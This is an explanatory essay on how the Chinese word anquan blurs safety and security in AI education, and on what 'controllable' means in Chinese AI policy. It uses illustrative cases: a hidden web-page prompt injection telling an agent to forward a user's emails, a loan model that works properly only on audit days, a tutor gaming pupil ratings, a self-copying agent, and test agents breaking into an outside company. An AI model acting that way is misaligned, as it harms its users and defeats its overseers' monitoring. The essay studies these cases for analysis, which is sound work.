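# Anquan in Chinese AI education: safety, security and controllability

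## The word anquan and where Chinese students meet it

Anquan (安全, ānquán) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. The phrase 人工智能安全 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán), "AI anquan", now appears in the titles of university lectures, student contests, company pledges and government frameworks. A writer in English has to choose between safety, meaning freedom from harm that a system causes through error, misuse or its own behaviour, and security, meaning the protection of something against a deliberate adversary. The Chinese phrase can mean either or both, and a reader cannot tell which from the phrase alone.

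Organisations that publish in both Chinese and English translate the phrase in different ways. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, used "safety" in the title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* and "security" in the framework's first principle. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville of China Media Project, describes a December 2024 pledge by a group of Chinese AI companies, who called it 人工智能安全承诺 in Chinese and promised "AI safety and security" in English. Ji Xiaoyu (冀)'s lecture at Zhejiang University, *人工智能安全*, covers poisoned training data, doctored inputs, stolen models and the defences against them, which an English-speaking department would almost certainly call "AI security". Concordia AI, an organisation that follows the field, writes "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

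Chinese universities are making AI a subject for all students. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued in April with four other state bodies, aims to make AI a public foundational course in higher education, with materials for each discipline. Students will hear much of what they are told about the dangers of AI under the heading anquan. That teaching may or may not cover the possibility that an AI system could pursue goals nobody intended, or that people could lose the ability to stop it.

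### The vocabulary

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security. A seat belt is an anquan belt (安全带), which guards against accidents, and the bag check at the entrance to a metro station is an anquan check (安全检查), which guards against people with bad intentions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the April 2026 plan, explains both meanings in a footnote and chooses between them case by case, so the same word becomes "campus safety" in one paragraph and a "security barrier" in another. Translators disagree about how best to choose. Other languages also use one word for both. A slide headed "Security vs safety" from the University of Edinburgh's course *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a single word each for Welsh, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

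Two compounds of anquan have settled meanings. State security (国家安全, guójiā ānquán), officially translated as "national security", is the protection of the state, including its political system. A poster urging citizens to report spies uses the word in this sense. Content security (内容安全, nèiróng ānquán) means keeping prohibited material, including politically prohibited material, out of what a service publishes or generates, as when a forum moderator deletes a banned post.

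Kekong (可控, kěkòng) means controllable. The word doesn't specify who has control, which matters little when firefighters describe a blaze as kekong but much more in AI policy. There, "controllable" could mean that an operator can switch the system off, that a company can govern what its chatbot writes, or that a country does not depend on foreign suppliers. Official texts often join the word to anquan in the formula 安全可控 (ānquán kěkòng), "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". The ministry's Chinese text of the 2026 plan, 教育部 (2026), uses a longer variant that adds "trustworthy" (安全、可信、可控). Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reads the formula's history as showing more concern with sovereign control over AI than with the technical safety of the systems.

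In everyday use, alignment (对齐, duìqí) means lining things up, such as text along a margin. Applied to AI, it means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Suppose a company trains an AI homework tutor to earn high ratings from pupils, and the tutor learns that pupils rate it highest when it gives them the answers. Nobody has attacked the tutor and its code has not failed, but it does what its training rewarded rather than what its makers wanted. In the April 2026 plan, "value alignment" (价值对齐) is a quality that the state should strengthen in large models built for education. The ministry does not list it as something for students to study, or specify whose values it means.

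Loss of control (失控, shīkòng) can describe a car skidding on ice. In AI, it means that people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or stop a system, for instance because a software agent has copied itself to machines that its operators do not know about. Misalignment is one possible cause. A lecture with "controllable" (kekong) in its title may be entirely about domestic chips and not cover loss of control, even though kekong and shikong share their second character, 控, "control".

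### Five places in the university

General AI courses (人工智能通识课) reach the most students. Computing staff, such as Fang Wei of Jiangnan University's School of Artificial Intelligence and Computer Science, typically build and teach them for undergraduates in any major. What is offered varies widely. A provincial office in Jiangsu announced a course of twelve class hours of live video for students across the province (*关于开设2024—2025学年第一期高等教育人工智能通识课的通知*, 2024). Nanjing Medical University (南京医科大学) offers general AI as a two-credit online elective (*2025-2026学年第二学期智慧树、超星尔雅平台在线课程汇总表*). For comparison, *国内外人工智能通识课程建设实践* (Fang 方, 2026) describes a 13-hour course at the University of Hong Kong that every undergraduate entering from 2025 must pass to graduate.

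Course designers also differ in what they put first. Huang (黄, 2026), in *北京师范大学人工智能通识教育*, begins a presentation of Beijing Normal University's plan with national rejuvenation, the power grid and the country's industrial base, and reaches the course only in the last of three parts. Zhou Zhihua, a vice-president of Nanjing University and a well-known machine-learning researcher, wants students to start by getting their concepts straight. According to the forum summary *2026年高校人工智能通识教育高质量发展论坛暨师资能力提升研修班会议内容摘编* (2026), he distinguishes "strong AI", which would have its own consciousness, from AI that is merely powerful, and says that most researchers aim to make tools, not to create life. This is a useful correction to science fiction, but it doesn't rule out loss of control, since a system could escape its operators' control without being conscious.

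In cybersecurity degrees, engineering lecturers teach AI anquan to students training to defend networks and data. One lecturer at Xi'an Jiaotong University (西安交通大学), whose *Teaching Information* page runs to spring 2026, has taught 人工智能安全与对抗, roughly "AI security and adversarial methods", in two successive spring terms, alongside courses on data security and network security. General AI courses also cover anquan. *大模型安全* (Wang, Zi and Liu, 王, 资 and 刘, 2026), the fifteenth lecture of a course on natural language processing, is about the anquan of large models. Its slides, whose file name contains the English word "safety", move from public opinion, privacy and data sovereignty to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its own rules.

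Full-time and part-time teachers teach national security education to students in all majors. Guangdong's education department (广东省教育厅, 2025) tells teachers in the province to use a national textbook, the *National Security Education Reader for University Students*. The ministry's aims for the subject include stronger political identification and the conviction that the interests of the state come first (*大中小学国家安全教育指导纲要*, 2020). *它山之石资料汇编* (2025), from Xi'an Jiaotong University's network centre, reports a compulsory one-credit course of 17 hours at Anhui Normal University from the 2024 intake, and one of 16 hours at Liaocheng University from the 2025 intake. Other universities also offer the subject as an elective, such as the 32-hour online course at Southeast University (东南大学), presented by five teachers from the police university (*通识选修课MOOC《当代大学生国家安全教育》课程介绍*, 2025).

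In this subject, students learn about AI as a field in which the state has interests to defend. In 2025 the University of International Relations and nine other universities launched a student case contest on the theme "AI and national security" (国际关系学院, *2025年首届"智安杯"大学生国家安全案例大赛竞赛手册*, 2025). Some students get both kinds of teaching at once. On 15 April 2025, national security education day, Beijing Jiaotong University (北京交通大学, 2025) gathered students of its cyberspace security school to watch a national class that a professor of Marxism, a cybersecurity lecturer and a specialist on the South China Sea taught together.

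Ethics modules are harder to identify as a separate setting. In Jiangsu, the teachers of the general AI course also cover ethics for the same province-wide audience. The last of the course's four aims is for students to learn about challenges "such as" privacy, the assignment of responsibility and effects on employment. This wording allows lecturers to cover alignment but does not require it.

Researchers in the field would teach specialist alignment courses to advanced computing students. China has such researchers. Concordia AI counted eleven groups that were central to work on the safety of the most capable AI models by spring 2024, most of them in universities, and found that alignment was their most popular topic. Its examples include Yang Yaodong's papers at Peking University. But Concordia AI was counting papers, which doesn't show how much alignment is taught. A doctoral student in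 one of these groups will learn a great deal about alignment whether or not the university runs a course on it, while an undergraduate at the same university may learn nothing about it.

### Absorbed or obscured

When Chinese teachers cover the risks of AI under the heading anquan, do they teach specific material on alignment and loss of control, or does the heading only seem to include those topics?

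A concern is absorbed if teachers cover it under the word anquan with its content intact. It is obscured if the word seems to cover it but teachers omit its content or replace it with something else. The two invented syllabus lines below have the same title and show the difference.

*Week 10, Safe and controllable AI (人工智能安全可控): why a model trained to please its graders may learn to mislead them; how its operators might notice; what they can do if it resists shutdown.*

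*Week 10, Safe and controllable AI (人工智能安全可控): the citizen's duty to protect state security; filtering unlawful output; keeping attackers away from the model and its data.*

The first line includes alignment and loss of control, while the second obscures them, although everything in it may be true and worth an hour of study. A student could pass that week and truthfully say she had studied safe and controllable AI without learning that a system can go wrong when no one is attacking it.

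Real courses will be harder to classify, because what a lecture "seems to cover" depends on its students. Ji's lecture belongs to a course on the security of the Internet of Things, where students expect to hear about attackers, so the absence of alignment from his list of topics misleads hardly anyone. The same list would be more likely to mislead if it made up the only week on AI risk in a course for historians and nurses. If a course has no anquan week at all, the teacher has left the topic out rather than obscured it. A slide that shows the word 失控 without explaining it is closer to obscuring than to absorbing, because the test is about content.

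Even a clear case of obscuring would not show that the word "anquan" caused it, because a lecturer who has never read about alignment will leave it out whatever the title or language.

### What could count as evidence

Official texts are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to read too much into, because they show only what ministries require, recommend or name. Five items in the April 2026 plan cover AI talent and literacy, including the new foundational course, but none of them uses the word anquan. It appears later, mostly where the plan regulates the AI tools that schools use. The plan therefore contains no instruction to teach AI anquan in any sense, though nothing in it prevents a lecturer from doing so. The Ministry of Education's (教育部) list of undergraduate majors, *普通高等学校本科专业目录* (2025), is even weaker evidence, since it sets the names and categories of degrees but not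 what lecturers teach.

Teaching materials are more direct evidence of what students are taught. A textbook chapter or a set of slides shows what somebody prepared for students to see, and a contents list is often enough to distinguish attacks on a model from a model's own misbehaviour. These materials do not show what the lecturer said aloud or skipped for lack of time, and universities that post their slides may differ from those that do not. Course titles alone are nearly worthless for this purpose because their meaning is what is in dispute.

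Of these sources, only surveys can show what students believe, and they rarely show where a belief came from. A student who fears loss of control may have got the fear from a lecture, a film or a chatbot. The wording is also ambiguous, since a student who ticks "very worried" about AI anquan could be thinking of leaked photographs, foreign hackers or the end of human control. Remarks in university news are weaker evidence than surveys. After the national class in April 2025, Beijing Jiaotong University quoted a third-year information security student as saying that cybersecurity was more than a technical problem and affected state security and social stability. He may well believe this, but he was speaking to his own university's newsletter about a class that his school had organised.

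## Safety and security told apart

The Chinese word anquan covers both safety and security, and people who write about AI in English disagree on how the two differ. Some distinguish them by intent, treating accidents as a matter of safety and attacks as a matter of security. Some use safety for harm that an AI system does and security for harm that people do to the system. Others distinguish them by who or what needs protecting, which might be the model, its owner, its user, a bystander or the state.

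Safety and security can be told apart by asking whether harm is accidental or deliberate, whether the technology causes or suffers it, and whether lives or property need protecting. For older technologies, the three questions usually give the same answer. A seat belt is a safety device because it protects a passenger's life from harm a car does in an accident, and a vault is a security device because it protects an owner's money from thieves who break into it. With AI, the answers can easily conflict. If extortionists flood a hospital's AI triage system with traffic until it stops working, the first two questions make this a security case because the attack is deliberate and harms the system, but the third points to safety because the patients in the waiting room most need protecting.

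### Accident or attack

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. They call an AI system safe if it avoids unintended harm to people, institutions and the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They call it secure if it stays "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A secure system maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (they cannot alter the system) and availability (they cannot stop it working). A security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants to get at it and a vulnerability the adversary can use.

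Their argument for intent is that accidents and attacks need different tools, which they illustrate with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message, *m*, over a noisy line, along with a checksum, *S*, which she computes using a public formula, CRC(*m*). Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives, *m′*, and checks that CRC(*m′*) = *S*. If noise has garbled the message, the check will almost certainly fail. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message passes about once in four billion times. But an adversary, Eve, can pass the check every time by writing a new message, computing its checksum and replacing *S* as well. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which nobody can compute without the secret key *k* that she shares with Bob.

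A defence that works very well against chance failures can be worthless against someone who chooses how to attack. This is a good reason to treat accidents and attacks separately, and Lin and colleagues give different methods for each. They list alignment training, tests under unfamiliar conditions and emergency shutdown for safety, and access control, encryption and checks for poisoned data for security. They class misaligned goals and risks to human survival as safety problems.

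By Lin and colleagues' definition, a model that resists shutdown is a safety problem, but their argument about tools does not obviously support that classification. Noise doesn't look for gaps in a checksum, but a capable system with the wrong goal might look for gaps in its restrictions, so an engineer who had to contain it would want defences designed for Eve. By that reasoning, the system is at least partly a security problem. Lin and colleagues also describe the "adversary" in safety work as complexity, uncertainty or incomplete understanding, which fits a medical model that misreads a blurred X-ray much better than a model that resists shutdown.

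In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI defined safety as protection against the harmful consequences of AI systems, including accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves from attack and compromise by others. It therefore left out the cybersecurity of model weights, data security and the physical security of laboratories, but included the use of AI to build biological weapons. It also included some topics it considered part of both, such as how well a model withstands adversarial attacks.

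Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, pairs the protection of AI systems with a more demanding idea of safety. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines safe systems as those that behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently" and in line with human values. A chatbot that treats one group of customers worse than another is unsafe by this definition. Such a case would hardly have mattered for Concordia AI's report, which was about the most capable models.

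### Four hard cases

| Case | Accident or attack? | Harm by the AI system or to it? | Who needs protecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model | Attack: security | To it: security | The owner, and later anyone the thief uses it against |
| An agent obeys a hidden instruction in a web page | Attack: security | Both | The user |
| A chatbot helps a poisoner | Unclear | By it: safety | The victim |
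| An agent under test breaks into an outside company | Depends whose intent counts | By it: safety | The company and its customers |

If a thief copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that the model consists of, both Lin and colleagues and Concordia AI would call this a security problem. The case is harder to classify if the thief then retrains the model so that it no longer refuses anything and rents it to fraudsters. Nobody is attacking the model at that point, but it is helping to harm people. Concordia AI counts misuse as safety, so the case would now fall under safety. Lin and colleagues could still call it security, because the fraudsters act deliberately.

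A traveller might ask an AI agent to compare hotels. One hotel's page contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to forward the user's emails to an outside address, and the agent does so. Lin and colleagues classify this attack, called a prompt injection, as security because somebody planted the text on purpose. If cases are sorted by the direction of harm instead, this one has two parts, because the attacker manipulates the system and the system then harms its user.

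Now suppose an honest software developer wrote the page and included the instruction "delete the old folder before you continue" for human readers. The agent deletes a folder of the user's photographs. It has again mistaken text it was reading for an order from its user, but there is no attacker, so under the intent definition this case counts as safety rather than security. Lin and colleagues partly anticipate this by describing an overly trusting model as a safety weakness that attackers can exploit. Still, the same fix would correct the mistake in both cases, so it would be odd to send them to different departments.

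The poisoner is the hardest case to classify by intent. He asks a chatbot which poison a laboratory is least likely to detect, and the chatbot tells him. He intends harm, so the outcome is not unintended on his part, but he has not attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. The case therefore meets neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions if they are read strictly, and both if they are read loosely. They acknowledge that misuse often falls where safety and security overlap, and their summary for chatbots puts avoiding harmful instructions under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security. A definition that assigns misuse to safety and deliberate adversaries to security has the same problem, because the poisoner is both a misuser and an adversary. Classifying the case by the direction of harm avoids this problem. It is a safety case because the chatbot contributed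 to the harm.

The last case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. For Hugging Face this was a security breach, whatever the cause. For OpenAI, the classification depends on who can be an adversary. Lin and colleagues give hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as examples, all of them people. If only people count, OpenAI had a safety failure that became a security failure at Hugging Face. If a program that plans and carries out a break-in also counts, there was intent, and the case looks like an attack. Asking about direction again clearly classifies the agents' behaviour as a safety matter, but leaves open what Hugging Face should call the same event.

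Classifying these cases by direction works better than classifying them by intent, but it puts the poisoner's chatbot in the same category as a system that goes wrong by itself. A cruder test is more useful than either for finding alignment and loss of control in a syllabus: whether the harm would remain if no one in the example meant any harm. Without the thief, the model would not be stolen, and without the poisoner, nobody would die. But the agent that misread the developer's page would still delete the photographs, and the agents under test would still break in. If every example in a course depends on a malicious person, the course has probably not dealt with alignment, whatever its title.

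### How Chinese marks the difference

Chinese writers who need to distinguish safety from security usually put another word in front of anquan. That word can name the source of the danger, as in 食品安全 (food safety), or the thing in danger, as in 信息安全 (information security). 人工智能安全 (AI safety or AI security) has the same form, and readers can take it either way. The English phrase "fire safety" is ambiguous in the same way, but nobody misreads it because everyone knows that fire is the danger.

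Engineering standards fix the meaning of some compounds. 功能安全 (functional safety) appears in the title of GB/T 20438, the Chinese version of the international standard IEC 61508. The standard covers electronic systems that keep machinery from hurting people, such as the circuit that stops a press when a hand comes too close, and addresses what happens if those systems fail. GB/T 22080, the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 27001, sets requirements for managing 信息安全 (information security), meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

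The title of GB/T 43267, a standard for road vehicles, includes the term 预期功能安全, "safety of the intended functionality". The term concerns harm from a system in which nothing has broken, such as a working camera that fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. This is closer to misalignment than functional safety is, because the harm needs neither a fault nor an attacker. But the engineers who developed the concept were concerned with the limits of sensors and software, not with systems that pursue the wrong goal. Chinese national standards also have an English title on the cover, which readers can check if they are unsure what a compound means.

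The nuclear industry uses separate Chinese terms for the two, 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 for nuclear security. China's Nuclear Safety Law (核安全法), in force since 2018, is mostly about preventing accidents and limiting their effects. Its term for guarding sites and materials against sabotage and theft is 安全保卫, which Chinese speakers shorten to 安保. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that sets guidance for the industry, publishes its Nuclear Security Series in Chinese as 核安保丛书.

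Even in the nuclear field, officials do not always use separate terms for safety and security. The Nuclear Security Summits held between 2010 and 2016 were largely about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, yet the Chinese government called them 核安全峰会, using the term for preventing accidents (核安全).

When no compound will do, a writer can add the English. In *此安全非彼安全* (roughly "This Anquan Is Not That Anquan"), Zhao Xingyu (赵星宇, 2026) of Wuhan University's cybersecurity school puts "AI Safety Summit" in brackets after 人工智能安全全球峰会, his Chinese name for the British government's 2023 summit. He also leaves the words "safety" and "security" in English within Chinese sentences, and his argument would be very hard to follow otherwise.

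### What translators do

Translators into English have to decide whether *anquan* means safety or security, which the Chinese author could leave open. Sheehan and Concordia AI both write "safety/security". This is honest, because readers can see that there was a choice, but it is clumsy and does not help much with a course title, where readers want to know which the lecturer meant.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) mostly renders *anquan* as "security". It contains excerpts from a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, which DigiChina, a translation project now hosted at Stanford University, published as the *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper*. The English version places Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, invented in 1942 to keep fictional robots from harming people, in the history of making AI "more secure and ethical".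 It classes algorithms that nobody can explain as an "algorithmic security" risk, biased training data as a "data security" risk, and mass unemployment as a "societal security" risk.

An English-speaking specialist would have called few of these "security". The translation does use "safety" in phrases such as "personal safety" and "public safety", where English idiom all but requires it. A reader who saw only the title would expect a document about cybersecurity, but it also covers unemployment. If the title had said "safety" instead, the same reader would have been surprised by the sections on censorship and on monitoring public opinion, which the think tank lists among the uses of AI for anquan.

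The compounds are not completely reliable either. In the white paper, "information security" mainly concerns the content that AI helps to spread, while in GB/T 22080, 信息安全 means keeping information confidential, intact and available. Someone who had learned the term from the standard would misunderstand the white paper, whether anquan was translated as "safety" or "security".

### English usage moves too

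The English terms can be unclear too. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "safety" in a broad sense. Lin and colleagues point out that it includes preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes", so the poisoner's chatbot is a safety problem under that definition. The report uses "security" much more narrowly, to mean resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or a leak of a model's source code.

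In February 2025 the British government began to class deliberate misuse of AI under security rather than safety. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023, as the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute was to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and its remit excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

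If both were right, the government had renamed the work without changing it. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, disagreed. It argued that the new remit covered harms with a clear perpetrator but left out systems that malfunction or resist shutdown, and compared this to checking an aeroplane's pilot but not the aeroplane.

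In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted the kind of independent evaluation that engineers apply to safety-critical equipment. Experts interviewed for Axios's *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) thought that much depended on how leaders defined safety, since a narrow definition might leave out bias.

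Kyle's written statement of 24 February, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), seems to weaken the Center for AI Policy's objection. He cited Bengio's report for the possibility that risks would come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and called the institute critical to dealing with them. So the government's idea of security now included risks that involve no malicious user. The AI Security Institute's home page still describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and the research featured there includes a study of how chatbots persuade people, which has little to do with protecting AI systems from attack.

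*Alignment and Safety Part One*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a political reason for such changes. According to the essay, opponents of AI regulation in the United States had linked the word "safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment and human extinction, and some people in the field switched to "security" in response. This is one writer's opinion and not evidence of what British ministers were thinking, but it is consistent with the fact that they made a point of saying the institute would not deal with bias.

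### One discipline or two

There is a case for teaching safety and security together if English speakers can't keep the two words apart. In *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), safety scientists at Central South University in Changsha, propose whole degrees that do this. They use "security and safety", shortened to "SS", as a single term. They report that China's official guide to graduate disciplines has listed "Intelligent SS" under safety science and engineering since January 2024. There is no undergraduate equivalent, and they want to create three new disciplines.

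Wu and colleagues distinguish the disciplines by what each protects. *Intelligent System SS* would protect AI systems from faults and attacks. *SS Intelligence Engineering* would use AI to protect everything else, including factories, roads, hospitals and national defence. *Intelligent Domain Risk Governance* would protect society from AI's side effects, such as deepfakes, discrimination and disputes over who is responsible for a misdiagnosis. In their example of the AI in a car, one group of specialists would make sure that it runs normally and that nobody can fool its sensors, another would choose and maintain it, and a third would write the standards and insurance terms.

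The best argument for this is that the same machine can both develop faults and come under attack. A self-driving car has to stay on the road in heavy rain, and also when someone has stuck a misleading pattern on a road sign. Wu and colleagues also argue that, because of AI, security researchers now have to consider whether a system can be trusted in itself, as well as whether outsiders can attack it. Lin and colleagues want separate definitions, but agree that safety and security work has to be done together. For instance, an emergency shutdown is a safety measure, but it is no use if an attacker can disable it.

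The argument against a joint concept is that one half can crowd out the other, and the proposal shows signs of this. Wu and colleagues tell the history of AI's own "security and safety" problems from 1950 to the present almost entirely as a contest between attackers and defenders, focusing on intrusion detection and malware. They do cite a 2013 paper by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox on keeping a superintelligent system under control. But it appears under the heading "safety" in their survey of how AI can improve workplace safety, in the same section as cameras that spot workers without helmets.

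For Intelligent System SS, Wu and colleagues do list loss of control ("autonomous evolution out of control") as a threat, along with a crisis of trust in human-computer interaction and the dangers of swarm intelligence. The core courses they suggest include adversarial machine learning, privacy computing, model testing, the security of AI chips and an introduction to trusted AI. The last of these could cover alignment, but no course has alignment in its title. Wu and colleagues leave the detailed curriculum to individual universities, so a graduate might learn about all the listed threats or only the external ones.

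Zhao argues that using 安全 for both safety and security causes problems when people interpret standards, analyse risks or work across disciplines. He proposes separate terms for academic papers and engineering documents. 安全 would mean safety, which he defines as freedom from intolerable, unintended harm, and 安保 (or 安保性 for the abstract property) would mean security, or resistance to adversaries. He does not ask anyone to rename existing laws and standards, and suggests using both vocabularies while the new one spreads in stages.

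Using 安保 for security, as Zhao proposes, would help a lecturer tell students which half of the subject a class covers. The nuclear industry has shown that Chinese can have separate words for safety and security. But 安保 makes most people think of guards at a gate or a stadium, which is awkward for someone defending training data. The Cybersecurity Law would also still be called the 网络安全法, so students would keep seeing 安全 used to mean security. Like Lin and colleagues, Zhao distinguishes the two by whether someone intends the harm, so the poisoner's chatbot would be as hard to classify with the new Chinese terms as it is in English.

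## What "controllable" means in "safe and controllable"

The word "controllable" in the official phrase "safe and controllable" (安全可控) would still be unclear even if every Chinese writer used separate words for safety and security. Suppose a hospital asks for bids on a "safe and controllable" AI system to read chest scans. One company offers a model that runs on Chinese chips and software. Another guarantees that its system will never tell a patient anything the law forbids. A third shows how a radiologist can overrule its system, and how an engineer can switch it off and restore last month's version. All three have answered the request honestly, but the hospital could buy any one of these systems without getting what the other two companies offered.

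The bids differ in who controls, what they control, what danger they have in mind and what means they use. English speakers need to ask these questions too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that even people who write at length about loss of control do not first establish what control is or exactly what people would lose.

### Three kinds of control

Control of supply means control over the chips, software and data that an AI system depends on. The state wants this control for itself or for Chinese customers because a foreign supplier might stop deliveries, hide a back door in a product or collect users' data. The state can write procurement rules, inspect source code and pay for domestic alternatives.

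Control of output concerns what a service writes, shows or recommends. The company that runs the service controls this, within limits that regulators set, to guard against prohibited or false material. Regulators usually put this under anquan rather than kekong, as in the "basic safety requirements" for generative AI, a national standard that CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*. But broadcasting officials have long wanted internet television to be 可管可控, "manageable and controllable". Computing students also meet a related but harmless use in 可控文本生成 (controllable text generation), which means getting a model to write in a chosen tone or on a chosen topic.

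Human control concerns an AI system's actions, including those that produce no text for people to read. The danger is that the system pursues a goal nobody intended and people notice too late or cannot stop it. To reduce this risk, people can test the system before release, monitor it, require human approval for important steps and keep a way to shut it down.

Even within this last sense, definitions differ on who has to be in control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a system operating "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it. If a criminal gang steals a model and runs it competently,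 Bengio's definition does not apply because the gang controls the model, but the government of the country where it was stolen would be unlikely to call it controllable.

### Five invented systems

The table judges five invented systems from the point of view of a Chinese customer and its government.

| System | Control of supply? | Control of output? | Human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model on Chinese chips that obeys its content filter but pursues a wrong goal when unobserved | Yes | Yes | No |
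| A foreign model, rented from abroad, that people can reliably correct and stop | No | Yes, while the supplier cooperates | Yes, while the supplier cooperates |
| A Chinese chatbot with no content filter, which its staff can stop at any time | Yes | No | Yes |
| A foreign model that a Chinese company has downloaded, filtered and put on its own machines | Partly | Yes | Unknown without tests |
| An agent on a foreign cloud service that has copied itself to machines its operators do not know about | No | No | No |

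Suppose the home-built model sorts applications for student loans. Its makers rewarded it for clearing the queue, and it has learned to reject complicated applications without reading them. It has also learned to recognise the days when auditors sample its decisions, and on those days it reads every page. Its rejection letters are polite and contain nothing unlawful, and no foreign government can interfere with it.

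The loan office could switch this system off in a minute, but has no reason to. Whether the office has lost control depends on the definition. It has under the European code's description, because the staff cannot *reliably* direct a system that behaves differently when they aren't watching, but not under Bengio's, because the way to regain control would be obvious once somebody noticed. The table's answer is "No" because people can't effectively oversee a system without knowing what it is doing. The system in this example doesn't need superhuman intelligence, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose some degree of control to AI systems far less capable than that.

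A model rented from a foreign supplier may behave well and be easy to correct, but the supplier could withdraw it tomorrow because of a new export rule. A procurement official could call the model uncontrollable and an engineer could call it highly controllable, and both would be right. The supplier's ability to turn it off is a form of human control, but from Beijing's point of view a foreign supplier should not have that control.

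A more common case is a company that downloads a foreign model. The developer cannot take back a file already on Chinese machines, which removes much of the supply risk. But the company did not see how the developer trained the model, so it cannot rule out a hidden flaw or back door. Filtering the model's answers also reveals little about what an agent built on it might do.

A lecturer who explained "controllable" using only supply and output would have to give the loan model full marks.

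### "Secure and controllable" technology, 2014 to 2017

The phrase appeared in trade disputes before AI policy. In September 2014, China's banking regulator and three other government bodies told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" information technology, with a target of about 75 per cent by 2019. Under detailed guidelines issued that December, sellers of some products would have to hand over source code or set up research centres in China.

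In a joint letter in January 2015, American business groups argued that the policy discriminated against foreign products and would weaken cybersecurity. The banking regulator suspended the guidelines in April. In July, however, the legislature wrote the phrase into Article 25 of the National Security Law, as a goal for core technology, critical infrastructure and important data. Forty-six business groups from several countries wrote to the premier, Li Keqiang, in August 2016 to object to a draft cybersecurity law and new rules for insurers.

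In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued trial rules for security reviews of network products and services. Reviewers were to examine a product's security (安全性) and controllability (可控性). They were to check whether outsiders could take over or disrupt the product, whether its supply chain had weaknesses, and whether its suppliers illegally collected users' data or exploited their customers' dependence.

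Those rules answer all four questions fairly well. Customers should control the product and their own data, the danger is an intruder or an untrustworthy supplier, and a government review is the means of ensuring control. Nothing in the rules suggests the drafters were thinking about a product with goals of its own.

They do leave open whether a foreign product could ever be controllable. A 2018 national standard, GB/T 36630, defines controllability as the customer keeping command of its data, control of the product and the freedom to choose another. A foreign company could in principle satisfy that, but foreign companies had reason to suspect that "controllable" meant "Chinese". In a single sentence in October 2016, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo to speed up the replacement of foreign technology with domestic, "independently controllable" (自主可控) products and to build a "secure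 and controllable" (安全可控) information technology system.

### Did Xi mean sovereign control?

At a Politburo study session on 31 October 2018, Xi told officials to assess and guard against AI's risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that the technology was "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The State Council had used almost the same words in its AI development plan of July 2017.

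Sheehan infers from the context that this phrase was about national security and sovereign control rather than technical safety. He does not say which words led him to this reading, but several support it. Xi mentioned national security in the same sentence as the phrase. Earlier in the speech, he wanted the core technologies of AI "firmly in our own hands". He had also used "secure and controllable" to mean freedom from foreign technology only two years before.

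The rest of the wording suggests a different meaning. Xi's demand for domestic core technologies comes in a separate passage and does not use the word kekong. The sentence after the formula concerns research into the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. The State Council's 2017 plan is more specific about the danger. Just before calling for "safe, reliable and controllable" development, it lists changes to employment, disruption of law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. Elsewhere it tells officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, to keep AI's development within a "safe and controllable" range.

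That list includes neither a chip embargo nor a machine that resists correction. The answers to the four questions are that the government controls the course of AI's development, through law and regulation, to prevent harm to society. This doesn't fit any of the three kinds of control well. It is closer to what a government means when it says inflation or an epidemic is under control.

Sheehan seems right that the leaders were not talking about the technical safety of AI systems. "Sovereign control" is also accurate if it means that the state should stay in charge of how AI affects the country. If it means independence from foreign suppliers, the formula's history supports that reading better than the 2017 and 2018 texts do.

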